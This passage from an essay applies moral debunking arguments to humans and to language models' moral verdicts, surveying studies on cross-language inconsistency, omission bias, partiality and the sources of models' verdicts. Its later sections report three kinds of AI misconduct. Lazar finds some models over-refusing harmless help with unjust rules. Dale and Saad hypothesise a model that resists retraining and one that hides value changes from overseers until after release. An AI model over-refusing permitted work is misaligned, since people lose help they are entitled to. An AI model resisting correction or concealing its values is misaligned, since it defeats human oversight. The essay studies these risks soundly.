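or about 86%. Huemer's rules bear on the numbers Frank starts with. If he eats meat, he has an interest in finding factory farming permissible. Lowering that 60% to 50% would raise the probability that both are wrong to 90%. But if he is fond of dogs, he may also have to lower his confidence that dog fighting is wrong. If that falls from 90% to 70%, the result is only 70%.

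The two methods therefore work well together, but Huemer's applies to more cases. To use Kumar and May's, we need verdicts on two cases and agreement about whether the difference between them matters morally. Consider the intuition that harmless sibling incest is wrong. We could compare the siblings with an unrelated couple, but people disagree about whether being siblings matters. Huemer's method lets us discount the intuition without settling that question, if there is evidence that an aversion formed in childhood would produce it whether or not such incest is wrong.

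We can sometimes get around this by comparing the circumstances of the people judging instead of the acts they judge. Kumar and May cite a study in which judges granted parole to about 65% of applicants just after a meal and to almost none just before one. If hunger explains the difference, the judges are either too harsh when hungry or too lenient when full. Kumar and May caution that one study isn't enough, and the applicants who came up before meals may have had weaker cases. The finding that students who had lived longer with a brother or sister judged incest more harshly also comes from comparing the circumstances of the people judging.

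Either premise can be false. Kumar and May apply their method to the drowning child, citing an experiment in which people seemed to feel less obliged to help children merely because they were far away. *Debunking Arguments* argues that later research shows this explanation is wrong. If so, the experiment gives us no reason to treat the two cases alike, though another irrelevant difference might still explain why we judge them differently.

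Whether the second premise is true often depends on how we describe the difference. Someone who supports affirmative action for black applicants but not for white ones may be better described as caring about a history of mistreatment than about skin color. That history could well be relevant.

Demaree-Cotton, in *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, raises the more basic objection that a belief can depend on an irrelevant factor without coming from a defective process. Someone who reads a story about slavery before one about a servant whose employer keeps his passport may notice that the servant isn't free to leave, which they would otherwise have missed. Their verdict depends on the order of the stories, but the order helped them see something relevant. Yeo likewise sets aside order effects that are due to learning. So we need to know how an influence worked, not just that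 the verdict would have been different in other circumstances.

### Does any of this require moral realism?

Huemer thinks only a realist can call an influence a bias. Kahane similarly argues that evolutionary debunking presupposes objective moral truths. Kumar and May disagree, saying that any plausible view of morality allows for mistakes, even one on which moral truth is relative or depends on our responses. For example, suppose what is right for a person depends on what they would accept after careful reflection. A juror who rejects racism but blames black defendants more harshly would still be making a mistake by her own standards.

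Whether we need moral realism to call an influence distorting depends on the influence. Almost everyone would disown a verdict that they reached only because of the order in which two stories appeared, so people with very different views of morality can call that a distortion. If all the members of a society favored their own group, and would go on doing so however long they reflected, a realist could say that evolution had misled them. But on the view that moral truth depends on their considered attitudes, they wouldn't have made a mistake. So Kumar and May don't need realism for the narrow arguments they recommend, but Huemer needs it to criticize a bias that people would still endorse on reflection.

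However, Kumar and May grant that evolution may be a particular problem, as Street argues, for realists who think moral truth is entirely independent of how people think and feel.

### Debunking only one's opponents

A person can follow every step of these arguments and still use them unfairly. In *A moral critique of psychological debunking*, Smyth (2021) imagines sincerely advising a friend to be kind and not seem too ambitious in her career. Someone overhears and says, "You're only saying those things because you're afraid she'll get the positions you want." Smyth observes that people often offer such explanations without gathering any evidence, and quotes the philosopher Annette Baier's complaint about "the laxness of its rules" when debunking becomes a game.

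Smyth objects mainly on moral grounds, because debunking someone humiliates them. Before doing it, a person should be reasonably sure of the real cause, have an aim that justifies undermining someone, and have reason to think that debunking will achieve that aim without doing too much harm. Smyth doesn't object to people examining the origins of their own views, and exempts philosophical arguments that aren't about particular people. But lax rules can weaken those arguments too.

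People also seem to apply different standards to explanations of their own beliefs than to explanations of beliefs they oppose. In *When and why people think beliefs are "debunked" by scientific explanations*, Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo gave people scientific explanations for religious, moral and scientific beliefs. Some explanations appealed to a part of the mind or brain working normally, and others to one working abnormally. People were more skeptical of an explanation for their own belief if it appealed to abnormal functioning, but less skeptical of such an explanation if it was for a belief they opposed.

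In the probability model, a double standard about bias can make someone more confident without giving them any new evidence. Suppose two people with equally good judgment disagree about immigration. If we treat them alike, their verdicts cancel out and each is 50% likely to be right. But if one of them assumes an even chance that bias fixed the other's verdict and no chance that it fixed their own, that person will think they are 73% likely to be right.

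One safeguard is to apply the same test to both sides of a dispute. Supporters of immigration may say that opponents are tribal, while opponents may say that supporters are mostly well-paid professionals who benefit from cheap labor and don't compete for the jobs. Each explanation predicts the view it is meant to explain, so anyone who accepts the first for that reason alone should also accept the second. To discount one side more heavily, they need evidence that the influence on that side is stronger, such as an experiment in which people's verdicts change with what they stand to gain.

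The same test can justify discounting some people's moral judgments more than others'. In the case of slavery, it cast far more doubt on the slaveholder's judgment than on the dissenter's.

It also helps to choose the moral premise before finding out whose beliefs it threatens. Frank will probably judge more fairly whether familiarity matters if he considers the question before hearing that familiarity might explain his views about meat. The experiments on settling a lawsuit gave some support to this approach.

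Even a fair test can give a one-sided result if we look for evidence on only one side. A vegetarian who collects studies of how meat eaters underestimate animals' minds should look just as hard for studies of whether vegetarians overestimate them.

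## How would discounting apply to moral verdicts learned from human text?

Many people now ask language models for moral advice. Developers train these models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of which people wrote. The text includes sermons, court rulings and online arguments, so predicting it well requires predicting what people will call wrong. In fine-tuning, developers train the model to answer questions. People or other models compare its answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some developers also write principles and have a model judge answers by them.

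It is unclear whether anything seems true to a language model, so its verdicts may not be moral intuitions in Huemer's sense. We can still treat them as testimony and ask what likelihood ratio each one has. The people who wrote the model's training text had children to favor and genes to spread, and the resulting biases may affect its verdicts even though the model has neither.

### Verdicts that change with the language

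Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, asked 13 models for moral judgments in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One set of dilemmas came with the majority judgments of people who speak each language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' agreement with those judgments was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi, with the other languages in between. Poor translation can't explain the gap, because the dilemmas and judgments were originally written in each language. On a separate test from China, the models agreed with the Chinese annotators slightly more when answering in Russian or English than in Chinese.

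Two faults could produce these scores. A model might carry English speakers' opinions over into Hindi, which would be a bias in a known direction, or it might understand Hindi less well, which would lower r, the chance of judging correctly without the bias. The researchers found some support for each explanation in one model's justifications for its answers. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, so one outlook does seem to carry over between languages. But in Hindi its justifications were mainly based on duty, which is closer to what the researchers expected of South Asian morality. If agreement was still lowest in Hindi, an imported outlook is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

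We can discount the verdicts without settling this. If a model calls an act permissible in English and wrong in Arabic, at least one answer is mistaken, and as with the order effects in the Loop case, we don't need to know which. This doesn't hold if the language of the question makes a moral difference, which it may sometimes do, since a question in Arabic could suggest that the person asking lives under different laws or customs.

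A model that disagrees with local people may still be right, because their judgments may also come from upbringing. Most tests of models' moral judgment overlook this. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers and found that 52 scored models' verdicts against a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowd workers or experts. A model tested this way scores better if it reproduces the human biases in the standard than if it avoids them. Almost all the theories behind the tests came from Western philosophy and psychology.

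Some researchers want models to fit local morality more closely. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), including Peter Railton, gave small models a list of 37 moral considerations and theories. A model picks those that suit the situation and the culture, then reasons from them in the user's language. With further training, this method raised scores on a six-language test by an average of 3.7 points out of 100, and by 12.9 points for one model in Malay.

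The test is about what a character with certain values would accept, and a model can judge that without endorsing those values. So this approach need not conflict with Huemer's, which discounts intuitions that are peculiar to one culture. Huemer's method even requires knowing what people in other cultures think. Older models were unreliable guides to this. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimates of moral attitudes in 55 countries with the World Values Survey. One small Gemma model's estimates correlated with the survey at 0.44, but several other models' estimates correlated negatively.

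### A preference for doing nothing

People tend to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from failing to act, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models favored inaction more than the people did. In a second study, which included 490 people, most models also tended to answer "no". Rewording a question could therefore change a model's advice about the same physical act, which didn't happen with people.

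In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often a preference for inaction determines a model's answer. They wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one pair, a badly injured deer is suffering and a friend could kill it painlessly. In the first version, the friend is waiting for your instruction, and the question is whether you will tell him to do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop him. Someone who answers based on whether the deer should die will say yes to one question and no to the other. A model that answers no both times has favored inaction regardless of what happens to the deer.

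The table gives the results for four of the eight models.

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome for the deer, patient, etc. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

With people, we rarely know b, the probability that a bias determined the verdict. It is hard to measure partly because someone who has answered one version of a question remembers it when they see the other. Researchers can estimate b directly for a model because they can put each version to it in a fresh conversation. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it prefers the same outcome in both versions, and that before we ask it, acting and not acting are equally likely to be right. If Gemma-3-12B then advises against acting, the probability that this is right rises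 only to about 59%, compared with 79% if it advises acting. For Gemini-2.0-Flash the figures are 75% and 68%, so we should discount its advice more when it advises acting.

These rates are probably too high for ordinary questions. The researchers chose dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting verdicts when they told it to answer as a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of philosopher. The eight models favored inaction in both versions of about 30% of these dilemmas, compared with 17% of randomly selected dilemmas. Larger models also did better than smaller ones from the same family, and today's leading models are stronger than any of the eight.

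The design also makes it hard to distinguish a preference for inaction from the tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. Inaction always corresponds to "no", so either would produce the same score. The distinction matters because hardly anyone thinks the wording of a question affects what is right, but many deontologists think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. Someone who holds that view could reasonably refuse both to order a killing and to stop one. As Kumar and May would expect, calling this pattern a bias requires a moral premise.

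Lee and colleagues reduced the preference for inaction by prompting models to consider moral principles before answering yes or no. Consistent answers became more common, but in some cases the models started favoring action in both versions. Counting only how often models chose inaction would not have revealed this opposite preference.

### Family, species and other groups

Language models can favor family in their moral verdicts even though they have no relatives. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers then replaced the hostages with "your family". Most models became more willing to break the rule when a relative's welfare was at stake, when the description mentioned the benefits explicitly,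 or when it described the suffering vividly. Most of these shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points.

In a survey of 132 people, relatives had the largest effect, about 12 points, and explicit benefits had the smallest, about 8. The order was reversed, on average, for the models. They seem to have learned our partiality, but not in the same proportions. A model asked about "your family" may also be predicting what a person with a family would do, in which case its answer isn't a judgment that the partiality is right.

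Irrelevant details of format can also change a model's answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, which examines dilemmas about driverless cars, concludes that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up. Sauter and Schirmer guarded against this by using three question formats, reversing the order of the answers and repeating every question ten times, safeguards that a single answer from a chatbot lacks.

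A model's bias can differ from what we would expect from its training text. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models on dilemmas involving legally protected characteristics. All the models had preferences between groups, and open models, which anyone can download, favored marginalized groups more strongly than closed ones did. If the models had simply copied dominant groups' loyalty to themselves, we would expect them to favor those groups. Fine-tuning against discriminatory answers may have caused the preference for marginalized groups. We should measure which group a model favors before discounting its verdict for favoritism.

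Jaquet's argument about tribalism raised the problem that everyone we can ask whether humans matter more than pigs is human. We can also ask language models, which aren't human and don't eat meat. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* includes a measure of how strongly models prefer saving humans to saving pets. But models may not give us an outsider's view, because they learned about humans and pigs from text that people wrote. If tribalism would lead those writers to rank humans higher whether or not humans matter more, a model that predicts their writing well would do the same.

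The footbridge case is similar. *A moral Turing test* reports that two GPT-3.5 models reproduced the human tendency to accept a sacrifice more readily when it is impersonal, like redirecting a trolley, than when it is personal, like pushing someone off a footbridge. The evolutionary explanation traces this tendency to ancestors who fought hand to hand, which the models didn't have. A model's verdict can therefore fit an evolutionary explanation even though natural selection never acted on the model. The explanation is still relevant, but only through the people who wrote the text the model learned from.

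### Interests of writers, developers and models

There is less evidence about self-interest. The most obvious worry is who wrote the text. Slaveholders could publish their opinions much more easily than the people they enslaved. A model trained only on American books and newspapers from 1750 would probably defend slavery, although the model itself would gain nothing from it. Similarly, most people who write about food today eat meat.

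Developers have interests too. A company may prefer a model that never helps anyone break a rule, because helping could bring lawsuits or bad publicity. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, describes an experiment in which people asked models for help getting around a rule. In some cases the rule was unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and helping would have harmed nobody. In others, the model would have been right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case, while xAI's Grok seldom refused in either. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude distinguished the cases better.

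If a model refuses just as often when a rule is unjust as when it is legitimate, its refusal has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is almost no evidence that breaking the rule would be wrong. Grok's willingness to help is equally uninformative. Lazar suspects that the GPT models' deference comes from the model spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This is plausible, but the experiment compared finished models without varying their training, so it can't confirm the cause or show that commercial interest was behind the deference.

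Cheung and colleagues found that language models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good. Models have no money or time to lose, which removes the usual motive for selfishness and might make them better judges. But other influences may still distort their verdicts. For example, the people who rate answers during fine-tuning may prefer generous-sounding advice whether or not it is right.

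A future model might have something like interests of its own. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, point out that holding a value often gives a system a reason to stop people from changing it, since the system would otherwise stop promoting what it values. So if a model judges that it would be wrong to retrain it, we should discount that judgment much as we discount the landlord's view of rent control. A developer who says that models have no moral claims also has a stake in the answer. Dale and Saad add that evolution may have biased people against digital minds, because our ancestors never had the chance to cooperate with any.

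### A model isn't an independent witness

If a model's moral verdict and our own both come from the same human culture, their agreement is weak evidence that the verdict is right, for the same reason that ten landlords' agreement is. Asking a second model may not help much, because developers train their models on overlapping collections of web text and sometimes on the output of one another's models.

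Lazar asks whether we would learn anything about morality if models trained by different means arrived at similar representations of moral concepts. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found something like this in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They studied 14 models from Western and Chinese developers and found internal distinctions between care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity that matched how people classify moral concerns. This is good evidence that human writing contains these distinctions, but it adds little to the case that they are moral truths, because we would expect models to learn them from that writing whether or not they were true.

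Coherence is also weaker evidence in a model than Huemer's example of six witnesses might suggest. Lazar describes a test of whether models' preferences are coherent. It checks, for example, whether a model chooses a benefit over an unrelated option more often when the benefit is larger. One model scored 10% before fine-tuning, while the best fine-tuned models scored between 70% and 80%. Lazar hypothesizes that a pretrained model is a mixture of a vast number of possible characters, and that fine-tuning brings one of them forward. If so, a fine-tuned model's verdicts are coherent partly because a company trained it to act like one character, and they would be just as coherent if that character were wrong about morality.

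If a model condemns something that nearly all its training text accepts, learning to predict that text doesn't explain the verdict. We could then give the verdict more weight, as we do with the views of people who opposed slavery in slaveholding societies. But first we would have to rule out that the developer trained the model to give that verdict.

### Testing where a verdict came from

A model's history is much easier to investigate than human evolution, which nobody can rerun to see whether people would still condemn incest without an inherited aversion to it. Researchers can compare a model before and after fine-tuning, search its training text, or change its internal state while it answers. With enough computing power, they could also retrain it without certain texts.

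Yu and colleagues examined models' internal states before and after fine-tuning. These states are long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it reads. The researchers recorded the numbers for short stories about one kind of wrong, such as cruelty, and subtracted the average for stories about other kinds. For cruelty, the result was a direction that represents care. Reddit posts that people had labeled as being about care tended to lie further along it, and adding it to a model's internal state changed the model's moral answers in predictable ways. The directions existed before fine-tuning, which altered only some of them, so the models must have learned the distinctions mainly from text.

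Another human pattern, the Knobe effect, appears to arise later, during fine-tuning. People are more likely to say that someone caused a side effect intentionally if it is bad, even when the person's attitude is the same. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested for this effect in three models using 80 scenarios. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring either way. The models rated how intentional the side effect was on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings for good and bad side effects largely overlapped before fine-tuning, but afterwards all three models rated the bad ones as more intentional.

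Fine-tuning may have revealed a pattern the model had already learned from people, rather than created the effect. A model that has only learned to predict text is often bad at answering questions with a number, and fine-tuning may have taught it to answer properly.

Raimondi and colleagues then replaced the internal state at a single layer of the fine-tuned model with the state from the pretrained model. At a critical layer, this eliminated the effect. They conclude that a specific set of layers holds the bias. I think the experiment locates the bias less precisely than that, because the state at any layer already contains the results of all the earlier layers, so the swap in effect replaces the whole first part of the fine-tuned model. Still, it shows that the effect depends on changes that fine-tuning made at or before that layer, which is more than anyone can show about the origin of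 a human intuition.

Sauter and Schirmer did something similar with partiality to relatives. They measured how a small Llama model's internal states differed between text about a stranger and text about a relative. Adding this difference to the model's states made it favor relatives more. Subtracting it removed the favoritism but lowered scores on tests of other abilities by one to three percentage points. When they subtracted it strongly enough, the model became less likely to break a rule for a relative than it had originally been for a stranger. We would expect the model to treat the two alike if they had removed only the information about kinship, so they may also have removed some of its general tendency to break rules.

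Farid and colleagues took a model whose developers have published its training data and searched that data for phrases that also appeared in the model's moral answers. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers belonged to passages that matched the training text exactly, so the model was not simply reciting. When it answered in Chinese, 89% of the matching web pages were in Chinese, and most came from Chinese sources. But they caution that a match doesn't show that a document caused the verdict. To show that, researchers would have to train the model without the document, or without a whole class of similar ones, and see whether the verdict changed.

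Even that experiment would not show whether humans should rank above pigs. If a model trained without any text by meat eaters no longer ranked them that way, we would know only that those writers had produced the ranking. To discount the ranking, we would still need a reason to think that they would have ranked humans higher even if that were wrong, such as the evidence that eating meat lowers people's estimates of animals' minds.

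### Should a model discount its own verdicts?

A capable model could apply debunking arguments to its own values, just as we can apply them to its verdicts. Dale and Saad argue that developers need to prepare for this as part of the alignment problem, the problem of making sure that AI systems act on appropriate values. Even an unsound debunking argument could lead a system to change its values.

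Developers can't easily keep such arguments away from a model. The premises are scattered throughout biology and philosophy, and a model that couldn't follow them would probably reason badly about other things. Dale and Saad add that a model might discover that someone had hidden the arguments and infer that they are good.

Another option is to teach the model the right response by example, but Dale and Saad see a dilemma in this. If the model imitates people who respond badly to debunking arguments, it will learn to do the same. If the developer wants it to imitate people who respond well, someone has to identify them, and the experts disagree. The experts' answers are also vague about how far to lower one's confidence and what to do as a result, and there are too few answers to train a large model.

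Training on feedback has a similar problem. It works well when judging an answer is easier than producing it. For example, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly choosing the better of two attempts, though few of them could have done one themselves. But judging a response to a debunking argument is about as hard as giving one. Dale and Saad think it would be foolhardy to base a high-stakes decision on how a person with no special training would respond to such an argument.

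A developer who did find good examples would still have to worry about how the model generalized from them. Dale and Saad imagine a system that learns to respond correctly to arguments like Jaquet's. It gives up the belief that humans matter more than other animals, because that belief comes from tribalism. It then discards other beliefs because they have the same source, perhaps including warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family.

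This system discards beliefs when it should only give them less weight, and it doesn't check whether they have independent support. A revisionary intuitionist would warn against both mistakes. But it would be hard to train a model to avoid them reliably, because philosophers disagree about where the argument should stop. Kahane would say that the system is merely being consistent. Dale and Saad assume that our beliefs about friends and family are warranted, an assumption Kahane thinks selective debunkers have trouble defending.

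Dale and Saad describe other ways the training could fail. A model might prefer goals that are easier to achieve, and so look for arguments to discredit its harder ones. It might hide a change in its values until after its release, like a child from a strict religious home who keeps quiet about her doubts until she leaves. It might also discount the values its developers chose for it, because people often try to influence others' values without much regard for truth.

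They conclude that it is safer for a model to revise its values too little than too much, because a wrong response to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful safe system dangerous, while a correct response wouldn't make a dangerous system safe. They compare civilization to a child with a long life ahead, for whom avoiding every mistake matters less than surviving and recovering from the ones it makes. A model should therefore keep its values by default, and people should be able to correct it.

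This argument is strong for systems that could cause an irreversible disaster, but weaker for an ordinary chatbot that only gives advice. It also depends on how bad the model's present values are. If the belief that animals matter very little is false, a cautious system would go on helping people harm billions of them while it waited for correction. Dale and Saad accept that acting on our values could be a moral catastrophe, though not obviously a worse one than we already cause. But the people who would correct the model may share its bias, as nearly everyone with power did in a slaveholding society.

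Some writers doubt that we should remove biases from models at all. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that many human biases work well in most circumstances, so developers would first have to decide which ones a model should keep. Giving a verdict less weight when there is evidence against it is less drastic than training a bias out of the model, and easier to reverse.

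### A parliament of models

Dale and Saad propose giving power to a group of models with different outlooks instead of to any one of them. The group could act only if a majority, or everyone, agreed. A debunking argument that persuaded one member would probably not persuade the rest, so a bad argument would usually lead to no action. People could then replace members or change the rules.

They suggest a small trial with three copies of GPT-4, one fine-tuned to respond as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist and one as a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would give them invented evidence that evolution, for reasons unrelated to moral truth, made us think premature death is bad. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person they believed to be real in exchange for a slight increase in the group's budget. If the rule required unanimity, one vote against would be enough for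 the group to pass the test.

The main weakness is that the members might not be independent. Copies of the same model share almost all their training, so a single flaw could make all three accept a bad argument. Fine-tuning three copies to sound like different philosophers might not change this much. Dale and Saad also suggest using different training data or different designs, which seems more promising. To keep members from colluding or adopting one another's mistakes, they suggest that members reason and vote separately.

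They acknowledge that the proposal assumes inaction is safer than action, which isn't true in combat or on a highway. The research on omission bias adds another difficulty, because what counts as inaction can depend on how a situation began. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient who may need surgery. A divided parliament would let the operation go ahead if the hospital had already scheduled it but would fail to arrange it otherwise, even though the patient's condition and the risks are the same. Requiring agreement before the parliament acts would therefore build in the preference for inaction that Lee and colleagues measured.

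### What developers ask of their models

Developers have started to publish the principles they train models on, and these differ in how much they leave to the model's own moral judgment. Lazar finds OpenAI's approach more legalistic and thinks the company deliberately uses its model spec to teach deference to authority. He prefers Anthropic's approach, which relies more on open-ended moral reasoning. In his view, no list of rules can cover everything an AI agent might encounter, so the agent must be able to recognize moral reasons for itself.

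The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other, a method called reflective equilibrium, and to remain uncertain between moral views instead of adopting one fixed theory. It also says that the flaws of Anthropic, or of Claude's time and place, shouldn't limit Claude's ethics. This leaves room for discounting an intuition because of where it came from.

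The constitution allows Claude to reach unconventional conclusions when it discusses ethics, but by default Claude should behave conventionally and respect the basic values that most people share. It should treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with those values as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. But Huemer would let the conclusion stand if a known bias explained the shared value better than the value's truth did.

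Separating thought from action in this way achieves much of what Dale and Saad want. A model can tell someone that an intuition about animals or distant strangers looks suspect, and that person can check the argument before anyone acts on it. But widely shared mistakes last longer. A model given the same instructions in 1750 could have explained to a slaveholder why his intuitions were unreliable, but if it followed his society's conventions, it would still have helped him run the plantation.
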